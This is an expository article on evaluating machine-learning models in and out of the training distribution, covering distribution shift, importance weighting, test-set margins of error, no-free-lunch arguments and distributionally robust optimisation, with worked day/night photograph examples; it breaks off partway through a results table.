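# In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation as Frameworks for Evaluating Learned Models

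## What a test score measures, and how deployment data can differ

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's performance on data it was not trained on. The two main ways to evaluate it are in-distribution evaluation, which uses new data of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution evaluation, which uses data of a different kind. The same model can do well on one and badly on the other, and specialists disagree about which should guide decisions about building and releasing models.

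### Risk, and how a test set estimates it

An *example* is an input paired with its correct label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". A model takes the input and predicts the label. A *loss* function scores each prediction by how wrong it is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, so the average loss equals the error rate. A *distribution* assigns a probability to every possible example, which determines how often each kind appears. P is the distribution that the training data came from, and Q is the distribution of the examples the model receives in deployment, or actual use.

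The *risk* of a model f is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

Here X is the input, Y is the label, and E_P is the average over all examples P can produce, weighted by probability. Replacing P with Q gives R_Q(f). A model's risk depends on the distribution, so its accuracy can only be stated for a particular distribution.

*Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a tutorial from the French computing laboratory LORIA, points out that nobody can calculate a risk exactly without knowing the true distribution, so developers use averages over samples instead. The average loss on the training sample is the *empirical risk*, and ordinary training picks the model that minimises it, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). A low empirical risk is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples, because a model that had merely memorised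 its training photographs would make no errors on them and might fail on the next one. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, as a *held-out test set*, and use them only to estimate the risk. The test set usually comes from a random split of one collection, which *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the "one simple trick" of machine learning. The model's error rate on the test set estimates R_P, with an error bar that narrows as the set grows.

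The estimate depends on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Identically distributed* means that every example comes from the same distribution. A traffic camera whose lens slowly clouds over breaks this requirement, because its pictures from the fifth year come from a different distribution than those from the first. *Independent* means that drawing one example does not affect the draw of any other. A thousand consecutive frames of one video are not independent, even if the lens stays clear, because each frame is nearly a copy of its neighbour, and the thousand hold little more information than a few would. If a random split puts neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets, the test set will contain many near-duplicates of the training data and the score will be too high.

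The test data must also be independent of the developer's choices. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual significance threshold by luck. A developer who tries enough models against one held-out set may likewise find one that scores well by luck.

With these terms the two kinds of evaluation are easy to state. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set them out as two cases. If the test distribution equals the training distribution, the evaluation is *in-distribution* (ID), and a random split is enough to carry it out. If the two differ, there is a *distribution shift* and the evaluation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). An OOD evaluation needs more design, because someone has to choose which other distribution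 to test on. (What the term means for a model trained on much of the web is itself in dispute.) Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the relation between the two risks as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + the price of changing distributions.

We can estimate the first term on the right from a held-out set drawn from P. Whether we can learn anything about the second term depends on how Q differs from P.

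### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A distribution over labelled examples can be split into two factors in two ways. The first uses how often each input occurs, P(X), and which label goes with a given input, P(Y|X). The second uses how often each label occurs, P(Y), and what the inputs with a given label look like, P(X|Y). The standard names for shifts indicate which factor changes and which stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an everyday example of each kind of shift.

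Statisticians call input variables covariates. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then classify cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but a picture of a cat is still labelled "cat".

In *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Suppose a doctor uses a model to predict diagnoses from symptoms, and an epidemic arrives. Many more patients now have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. As a rule of thumb, the textbook suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

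In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different label. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation that is correct for one region may be wrong for another. Some authors, including Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, also use the term for new classes, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs.

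Concept shift is the hardest of these to notice because it need not change the inputs. Developers can look for covariate shift in unlabelled deployment data, but that data may show no sign of concept shift. In the textbook's extreme case, the inputs stay exactly the same while the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, so no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change.

### Model A by day and by night

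Suppose that Model A classifies photographs, with an error rate of 2% on those taken by day and 20% on those taken by night. Of the training data, 90% are day photographs. Its risk under P is then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%,

and a held-out set from the same collection will show an error rate close to that. In deployment half the photographs come from the night:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The two lines differ only in the proportions of day and night; Model A and its performance in each condition are the same. In Zhao's equation, the loss from changing distributions is 7.2 percentage points.

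A developer who knows the new proportions can calculate the 11% without labelling any photographs from deployment. The method, *importance weighting*, weights each test example by the frequency of its kind under Q divided by the frequency of that kind under P. The calculation below uses a test set of 1,000 photographs that matches the expected figures exactly.

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
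| Test photographs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 18 | 20 | 38 (3.8%) |
| Weight, Q/P | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| Errors × weight | 10 | 100 | 110 (11%) |

In general, the risk under Q is the sum over inputs x of Q(x) times the expected loss at x. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives the sum of P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × the expected loss at x, which is an average under P with weight Q(x)/P(x). The expected loss at x must be the same under both distributions, and this holds under covariate shift because P(Y|X) stays fixed. In the example, the night photographs in deployment have to resemble those in the test set. If they come from a worse camera, the 20% no longer applies and the 11% is wrong.

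The idea entered this literature as a way to train models. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, weighted the training examples and studied which weights are best as the sample grows. The best weights are the ratio Q(x)/P(x) if the family of models cannot represent the truth exactly, and equal weights if it can. For example, a family too simple to fit both day and night must fit one less well to fit the other better, and the weights determine the balance, whereas a family that can fit both does not face this trade-off.

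Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, moved the weights from the training examples to the held-out errors, as in the table. They proved that the weighted held-out error is an almost unbiased estimate of the risk in deployment for any loss function, model and training method, provided that the ratio is known and finite. The estimate is not exactly unbiased because holding one example out leaves one fewer to train on. They also tested the method on an artificial problem, fitting a straight line to a curve with 150 training inputs centred on 1 and the test inputs centred on 2. They used a held-out score to choose the fitting procedure's one adjustable setting. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with the ordinary held-out score and 0.077 with the weighted score. Choosing the setting by the test errors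 themselves, which no real developer could do, gave 0.069.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratio. For covariate shift, Dive into Deep Learning describes a method that needs only unlabelled inputs from deployment. The developer trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. An input's weight is near 1 if the classifier cannot tell which set it came from, and large if the classifier assigns a high probability to deployment.

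For label shift, the weight depends only on the label, and it can be calculated from the model's known error rates and how often the model predicts each label in deployment. Suppose a diagnostic model flags 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, and in deployment it flags 13.5% of all patients. If p is the share of patients who are ill, then 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.135, so p is 10%. If 1% of the patients in the training data were ill, each ill patient in the test set gets a weight of 10. Concept shift has no comparable remedy, because the old labels are out of date.

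### Snow, and the limits of reweighting

Importance weighting increases the variance of the estimate, and the increase grows as the overlap between P and Q shrinks. In the table above, one additional error on a night photograph raises the unweighted score by 0.1 percentage points and the weighted score by 0.5. If night photographs made up only 1% of the training distribution, the test set would hold about ten of them, each with a weight of 50, and a single error would move the estimate by 5 points. At one night photograph in a thousand, the weight is 500, and the estimate shifts by 50 points depending on whether Model A gets that photograph right. Practitioners often make the weights less extreme to reduce this variance. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) does so by raising the ratio to a power below 1, which introduces some bias.

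When the share under P reaches zero there is nothing left to weight. Suppose that a tenth of deployment consists of snow scenes, that the rest divides equally between day and night without snow, and that no snow scene ever occurs under P. Write s for Model A's unknown error rate on snow. Its risk in deployment is

0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.10 × s = 9.9% + 0.10 × s,

which lies anywhere between 9.9% and 19.9%. The test set cannot narrow that range, however large it grows, because it contains no snow. A developer who runs the weighting anyway still gets a number. With weights of 0.5 for day and 4.5 for night, the weighted error comes to 9.9%, as though Model A never failed on snow. If the developer rescales the weights so that they average 1, the result is 11%, as though snow were exactly as hard as everything else. Both figures are assumptions about s, and nothing in the calculation warns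 that they are.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. Raising the share of night photographs from 10% to 50% changes the proportions within the support of P, while photographs of snow lie outside it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that weighting requires every input that can occur in deployment to have a density of at least some fixed ε > 0 in the training distribution. The estimate gets noisier as the largest ε that meets this condition gets smaller, and if none exists, the method does not apply without modification. The condition is hard to check for real photographs because no photograph recurs exactly. The developer must first choose which features to compare, and one who sorts photographs only into day and night will not discover that the training data lacks snow.

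The textbook describes a costly case in which its authors advised a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. The authors told the company that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. They also judged that conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem. The support condition would lead one to expect this difficulty, since the test would have to clear healthy older men and the data included none.

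Zhao gives a short proof that no training method is guaranteed to overcome this gap. The proof considers two worlds that have the same labels outside the snow scenes and different labels on every snow scene. Training data without snow are identical in both worlds, so any method produces the same model in both. On each snow scene, that model is wrong in at least one of the two worlds. Model A may still do well on snow if snowy streets resemble other streets in the respects that matter, but that is an assumption that data from P alone cannot establish.

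There are three views on what to do about this. One is to test on P and rely on the result. Another is to prepare for distributions other than P, either by minimising the highest risk over a stated set of them or by relying only on relations between input and label that hold in every environment, meaning every hospital, camera or year that supplies data. The third is that there is no fixed Q, because deployment keeps changing, partly in response to the model. Proponents of these views disagree on four questions: whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, whether training methods built for distribution shift beat ERM, what "out-of-distribution" means for a model trained on web-scale data, and whether random checks in deployment can guard against rare or deliberate failures.

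## The case for testing on data from the training distribution

People test on P and rely on the result mainly because a held-out score comes with a guarantee. The guarantee gives the score a margin of error that holds for any model, whether it is a straight line, a neural network or a table of guesses. The idea comes from statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began to develop in the 1960s. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a related standard, "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires a learner to succeed with high probability for any distribution of examples, as long as the training and test examples both come from it.

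Moritz Hardt defends the practice by pointing to its results. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the complaints against benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compete, but argues that anyone who thinks progress in artificial intelligence is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows from Hardt the phrase "iron rule" for the custom that a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous score. Hardt reports that the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well from one dataset to another but their accuracies do not, so he treats the ranking as the main scientific product of a benchmark. But a hospital that wants to know how often a model will be wrong needs the error rate itself, and therefore needs the guarantee.

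### The margin of error on a held-out set

Let R be a model's true error rate under P and r its error rate on n held-out examples. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

Pr( |r − R| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the full proof. Let Z be the loss on one example minus R, so that Z averages zero. The score is too high by at least ε when the sum of the n values of Z reaches nε, or equivalently when e^(λ × sum) reaches e^(λnε), for any λ > 0. The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold is at most its average divided by the threshold. Because the examples are independent, the average of e^(λ × sum) is the product of n separate averages, each at most e^(λ²/8) because a loss lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the score is too high by at least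 ε is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε minimises this bound and gives e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers scores that are too low, which is why the final bound has a factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the 95% margin:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ) = √( 3.69 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.014 for n = 10,000.

An error rate measured on 10,000 examples is thus within 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate with 95% confidence, and halving the margin takes four times as many examples. If Model A's measured error rate is 3.8%, the interval runs from 2.4% to 5.2%. This interval is cautious because the inequality covers the worst case, a model that errs half the time. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* also gives an approximation based on the variance of the measured error rate, R(1 − R)/n. Under this approximation, two standard deviations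 are 1 point for a model that errs half the time and about 0.4 points for Model A.

The margin is for one model, chosen before anyone looked at the test set. Developers usually compare many, and one of them may score well by luck, as in the jelly-bean cartoon. The usual correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the M models, so that the chance that any score misleads is still at most 5%:

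ε = √( ln(2M/0.05) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. The margin depends on the number of models only through the logarithm of that number, so comparing many more models widens it only slightly, as long as the developer fixed them all in advance.

### Guarantees for a model chosen on the training data

A similar margin around the error on the training set would remove the need for held-out data, but it must account for the fact that training chooses the model for its low error on those same examples. A *uniform convergence* bound does this by covering every model that training could have chosen. If the number of possible models is finite, the formula is the one above, with M now counting all of them.

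That count is enormous for a neural network. A small one with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 10,000 training examples, the formula gives a margin of about 3,300 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 1.4 points would take about 60 billion training examples, whereas the held-out set needed 10,000.

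Vapnik and Chervonenkis improved the bound by counting the different labellings that a class of models can produce on the training sample, since models that label the sample identically are interchangeable on it. Their measure of flexibility, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because a line can separate three suitably placed points into any two groups but cannot do this for any set of four. The margin is then roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to n, for any distribution. The improvement is large for simple models. Deep networks, however, can fit even random labels on large collections of examples, and Dive into Deep Learning says that the standard bounds, applied straightforwardly, are powerless to explain why such networks do well on new data.

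Uniform convergence can give a reason, before any testing, to expect that a kind of model will generalise, while a held-out score shows only afterwards whether one particular model did. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model usually needs the held-out score. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, remarks that a usable theoretical guarantee would leave hardly any need for held-out sets.

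### What happens when developers reuse the test set

The correction for 1,000 models fails if the developer looks at some scores before building the next model. With k models and n test examples, the error is of order √(log k / n) if the developer chose the models independently of the test set, but a simple adaptive strategy can bias the score by as much as √(k/n) (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019).

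Roughly, the strategy starts with a two-label task and 1,000 "models" that guess at random. The developer scores each model on the same 10,000 test examples, reverses all the answers of any model that gets half or fewer right, and then lets the 1,000 vote. Each model now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined model scores about 60% on the test set but is right only half the time on fresh data. The 2.3-point margin does not apply because the developer has in effect chosen among 2^1000 possible voting models, for which the formula gives a margin of 19 points.

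Statisticians advise leaving the test set untouched until the end, but machine learning researchers have put their test sets on the internet. Seldin considers many popular public datasets heavily overfitted as a result. Replication studies suggest otherwise, including one that collected new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites these studies and attributes their results to the similarity between successful models. If a thousand models mostly make the same mistakes, testing them all gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. The worst case is mathematically possible, but it requires a developer who behaves much like the one with the voting scheme.

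Developers who do not want to rely on this can retire each test set after a round of comparisons and use it for tuning from then on. They can also access the test set only through a program called the *reusable holdout*, which Hardt developed with Cynthia Dwork and others. The program returns the training score when it roughly agrees with the held-out score, and otherwise returns the held-out score with random noise added, so the developer learns little about the individual test examples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst used one held-out set both to check which attributes correlated with the label and to score the classifier built from them. The scores were misleadingly good with an ordinary held-out set, but not with the reusable one.

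### No free lunch

None of this gives a margin for R_Q, and defenders of ID testing argue that nothing could without further assumptions. Their argument draws on the *no-free-lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner is told whether six of the kinds are tasty and must predict the other two. Of the four possible outcomes for those two, any prediction gets both right in one, one right in two, and neither right in the last. The learner's average error is therefore one half, and so is that of every other learner, including one that predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests. Wolpert's theorem extends this result to any finite set of inputs. Averaged over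 all possible problems with equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs it has not seen.

If Q consists of the two unseen kinds of bowl, the learner is in the same position as Model A on snow, and its error under Q cannot be estimated from the six known labels alone. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the same point for classifiers in general, since one can construct a distribution that gives a classifier essentially any error rate on unseen points. Anyone who promises good performance under Q must therefore assume some link between P and Q. Importance weighting assumes one such link, and the methods in the next two sections assume others.

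The reply is that the oatmeal example contains no distribution shift. The two unseen kinds of bowl may be as common under P as the other six. A developer who trains on P and hopes to do well on new examples from P also relies on an assumption, the procedure's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one model over others that fit the training data equally well. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that theory can justify a procedure relative to a chosen class of models, but that no class has an absolute justification. So if the no-free-lunch argument counts against OOD claims, it seems to count equally against ID claims.

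Defenders of ID testing can answer that they are measuring a model, not searching for a good one. Developers will see a bad held-out score if their inductive bias was wrong for the problem, but they will not detect a wrong assumption about Q until data from Q arrive.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that even interpreting a held-out score requires assumptions about which problems are likely. He imagines two scientists with the same list of algorithms. One picks the algorithm with the best score on held-out data, and the other picks the one with the worst. Over all possible problems, the two do equally well on average. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a separate coin flip settled the label of every possible photograph. Nearly every model would score close to 50% on a held-out set, as the inequality requires. A very lucky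 model might score 96%, but its expected accuracy on photographs outside the training and test sets would still be 50%. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such luck before anyone draws the test set. To conclude from an observed 96% that the model is good, we must also believe that we probably do not live in such a world.

That belief is an assumption, though a mild one. Wolpert himself notes that nobody disputes it, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving equal weight to all possible problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The theorem applies to both sides, so it supports the ID view less than the argument from it suggests. The ID view still has a practical advantage, because a developer can usually draw more examples from P to check an assumption about P but often has none yet from Q.

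### Ten images per patient

The guarantee also depends on independence, which can fail even when every example comes from P. Suppose that a test set of 10,000 medical images contains ten from each of 1,000 patients, and that the model's losses on two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. If each loss has variance σ², the sum of ten independent losses would have variance 10σ². The correlation adds 0.5σ² for each of the 90 ordered pairs of images from a patient, which brings the total to 55σ². The variance of the test score is therefore 5.5 times as large as it would be with independent images, so the score is only as precise as one from 10,000/5.5, or about 1,800, independent images.

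Hoeffding's proof fails here at the step that turns the average of a product into a product of averages. We can repair it by treating the patient as the unit, because the patients are independent and each patient's average loss still lies between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000, the margin is 4.3 points instead of 1.4. This margin holds for any correlation within patients, so the developer does not need to estimate the correlation. The developer could shrink the guaranteed margin by adding patients, but not by adding images of the same patients.

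Splitting images at random also inflates the score when the dataset has several images of each patient, as it does with neighbouring video frames. If each patient has ten images and a fifth of all images go to the test set, a patient with an image in the test set has only about a one in two million chance of having none in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising patients, perhaps from an implant or the shape of their ribs, and recalling their diagnoses. A larger test set does not correct this, but a *grouped split* does, because it puts all of a patient's images in the same set.

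The right split depends on what will be new in deployment. If a clinic will use the model only to follow patients whose earlier images are in the training set, splitting within patients may be appropriate. If the model will be used at new hospitals, even splitting by patient makes the test too easy, and whole hospitals should be held out. Similarly, to see how much performance on product reviews varies over time, Seldin suggests training on earlier reviews and testing on later ones.

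### Drawing the test sample from the population served

Hoeffding's proof assumes only that the test examples are drawn independently from the distribution in question and that the model was chosen without them, so it holds regardless of the training data. If Model A's developer labels 10,000 random photographs from deployment, the score is within 1.4 points of R_Q with 95% confidence, even though the training photographs came from P. Any snow scenes will appear in the sample about as often as they do in use. The test sample should therefore come from the population the model will serve, whatever data the model was trained on.

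*train test split* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, disputes the claim that benchmarking cannot predict performance on new data. The practitioner recalls many cases in which an i.i.d. test set built to mirror the deployed environment was an excellent predictor. The post adds that many teams outside universities keep refreshing the test set with new data and move the old test data into training. This is one practitioner's recollection, not a measurement, but it describes the conditions under which the theory would lead us to expect success.

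Following this advice takes some work. Mindful Modeler's *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* considers the claim that a model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists do. Supporting that claim would require a test set that matches the mix of healthy and ill patients, the difficulty of the cases and the image quality that radiologists see in a typical year. Someone has to define that population, draw a random sample from it and label the sample correctly.

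The population must also exist before release and stay the same afterwards. A company about to enter a new country has no users there to sample, and a camera installed in June will record no snow for months. Refreshing the test set helps with gradual change, but the score always applies to the period when the team collected the data. In some uses the model itself changes the population. In Seldin's example, a system predicts congestion on a network, and once operators reroute traffic according to its predictions, the predictions no longer hold.

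Finally, the margin applies to an average. A failure on one photograph in 10,000 adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, and a test set of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no cases of it.

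## The case for preparing for the worst distribution in a set

A low average error rate can hide a high one for particular people or places. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognition, which is less accurate for people with minority accents. Reweighting the test set would correct the average for a new mix of users, but Duchi and Namkoong point out that developers usually do not know the new distribution, Q, before deployment and cannot collect data from it.

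*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the single unknown Q with a set of candidates. The developer states an *uncertainty set* U of distributions that deployment might bring, and training looks for the model whose highest risk over that set is lowest:

minimise over f: max over Q in U of R_Q(f)

If the highest risk is 8%, the model's risk is at most 8% under every distribution in U, so the developer does not need to know which one will occur. ERM is the special case in which U contains only P, and the training sample approximates P. The idea draws heavily on operations research, where Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues studied decisions under uncertain probabilities in 2013.

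### Model A against Model B

Suppose a developer can release either Model A or a Model B, which errs on 4% of day photographs and 8% of night photographs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error by day | 2% | 4% |
| Error by night | 20% | 8% |
| Average, 10% night (P) | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Average, 50% night | 11% | 6% |
| Worst group | 20% | 8% |
| Worst 10% of photographs | 38% | 44% |

Model A has the lower average error under P, and Model B has the lower *worst-group error*, which is a model's error rate on the group where that rate is highest. If n is the share of photographs taken at night, the average error is (2 + 18n)% for Model A and (4 + 4n)% for Model B. These are equal at n = 1/7, so Model B has the lower average error when more than about 14% of the photographs are taken at night.

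The developer could have two reasons to choose B. One is uncertainty about Q, which applies only if the night share might rise above 14%. The other is concern about who bears the errors, which applies even if the share stays at 10%. In 1,000 photographs from P, B makes 18 more errors than A by day and 12 fewer by night. ERM weights all errors equally, so it selects A. But if night-shift workers take nearly all the night photographs, choosing A means the model fails on one in five of their pictures so that other people's error rate can be 2% instead of 4%.

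### Balls around the training distribution

When the developer has no groups in mind, the usual set is a *ball*, which contains every distribution within some distance of P. An *f-divergence* measures that distance through the same ratio that importance weighting uses:

D(Q, P) = E_P[ φ(Q/P) ]

The function φ is convex with φ(1) = 0, and φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The maximisation finds the least favourable weights that keep D below a chosen radius, whereas in importance weighting the developer supplies the weights. As before, no weights can add snow, because it never occurs under P.

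One choice of φ allows any example's weight to rise by a factor of up to 1/α and no further. The highest risk is then the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples, which finance calls the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). It can be written as

CVaR_α(f) = min over η of { η + E_P[ max(loss − η, 0) ] / α }.

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction from the rest, so examples with losses below it have no effect on training.

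Minimising CVaR works well when losses vary by degree. Suppose 90% of people have a measurement near 0 and 10% have one near 10, and a model must predict one number for everyone under squared-error loss. Minimising the average loss gives a prediction of 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution moves towards 5, which minimises the larger of the two groups' errors. Duchi and Namkoong proved this for any finite number of groups with normally distributed noise, and the method doesn't require group labels.

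They also trained linear classifiers on 100 simulated examples and then rotated the true boundary between the two classes. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations, the model trained on the largest uncertainty set did best.

Protecting against a larger set of distributions requires more data. For one of the larger sets that Duchi and Namkoong study, halving the error takes about eight times as many examples instead of the usual four, and they proved that no method can do substantially better in general.

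### Why these balls change little for classifiers

The last row of the table shows a problem. Model A's errors make up 3.8% of photographs, so they all fit within its worst tenth and make up 38% of it. Model B's errors make up 4.4% of photographs and 44% of its worst tenth. The set includes a deployment with only night photographs, where B is better, but it also includes a less favourable distribution for each model, concentrated on that model's own mistakes. B's mistakes are mostly on day photographs, and nobody expects deployment to concentrate on them.

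Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that the same thing happens with every f-divergence ball. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the highest risk over the ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their average risk, as long as the highest risk is below 100%. Once a classifier reaches 100%, every classifier with a higher average risk does too, so classifiers can tie but their order never reverses. Because the loss has only two values, the least favourable weights shift probability from right answers to wrong ones, and how far they can shift it depends only on the total share of wrong answers.

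For example, a KL ball needs a radius of about 0.51 to include the deployment in which half the photographs were taken at night. The highest risk over that ball is about 35% for Model A and 36% for Model B, but the actual risks in that deployment are 11% and 6%.

Hu and colleagues found that training classifiers with a smoother loss, as developers do, does not remove the difficulty. For two-class problems, they showed that a solution of DRO training is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, without making the classifier's error rate robust to shift. Regression is different because developers usually train and test with the same loss.

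Their remedy lets the developer sort the data into groups and allows only the proportions of the groups to change. They compared the methods on eight datasets using linear classifiers, with the class labels as groups. On the census dataset Adult, the ordinary error was 15.3% for ERM, 15.4% for the unstructured ball and 18.7% for the grouped version. Under the least favourable class proportions in a KL ball of radius 0.5, the errors were 30.4%, 30.4% and 19.1% respectively. On satimage, however, the grouped version had about the same worst-case error as ERM (39.6% against 39.5%) and a higher ordinary error (32.2% against 25.2%).

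### Wasserstein balls and adversarial examples

A *Wasserstein* ball can include inputs that never occur under P. Its distance measures how far the examples of P would have to move in input space to turn P into Q. In the strictest version, each example may move by at most ε. The highest risk is then the average over P of the highest loss within ε of each example. Training against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model err, minimises the same quantity.

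The contents of a Wasserstein ball depend on how the developer measures the distance between two inputs. Falling snow changes nearly every pixel of a street scene, so a small ball in pixel space excludes snowy scenes but includes faint patterns of noise that no weather would produce. Computation is also harder. Duchi and Namkoong note that Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only under restrictive conditions.

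Small balls can also miss changes in proportions, as Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Going from 10% night photographs to 50% means moving 40% of the probability from day scenes to night scenes. If no example may move by more than ε, the ball includes this change only if ε is large enough to turn a day photograph into a night one.

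### Group DRO, step by step

*Group DRO* defines U as the set of all mixtures of groups that the developer has named in advance. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Minimising the highest risk over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the same as minimising worst-group error. In a medical application, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests they have had. The proportions of these groups in the training data reflect which tests doctors ordered, and could change as clinical practice does.

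*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm for training neural networks this way. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights sum to 1.

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Calculate the model's loss on the example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
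4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose day and night start with equal weights, s is 1, and the losses stay at 0.02 and 0.20. After ten updates for each group, night has 86% of the weight, so night examples influence the model far more than day examples do. In real training, the night loss then falls and the weights shift more slowly.

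An earlier algorithm put all the weight on whichever group had the highest loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Updating the weights gradually does not always solve this. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) reports that the single-step method often failed to converge in its experiments, even after extensive tuning. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that the weights can collapse onto a single hard group when the dataset is small, and adds a penalty that pushes them towards equal values. One group in that study, women with a particular lung cancer, had only five training scans.

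### Large networks and the need for regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks whose training data contain a *spurious correlation*, one that does not hold in general. In Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

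Group DRO gave large networks little or no benefit on two of the three tasks when they were trained in the usual way until they fitted the training data. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both scored about 95% on average and 41.1% on blond men. Both models labelled almost every training photograph correctly, including those of blond men, and failed only on new examples. When the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is close to zero in every group, so the ERM model already minimises the worst-group training loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO did improve worst-group accuracy, from 60.0% to 76.9%.

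Group DRO helped much more when the developers used *regularisation* to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameter values far more than usual or by ending training early. A network that cannot fit all the data must be less accurate on some of it. Under ERM it loses accuracy on the rare group, because errors there have little effect on the average, while group DRO prevents this. With early stopping, accuracy on blond men was 25.0% for ERM and 88.3% for group DRO.

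That comparison overstates group DRO's advantage, because early stopping made ERM worse. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. They included a simpler method that samples every group equally often during training. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task and smallest training group | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
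|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (56 waterbirds on land) | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
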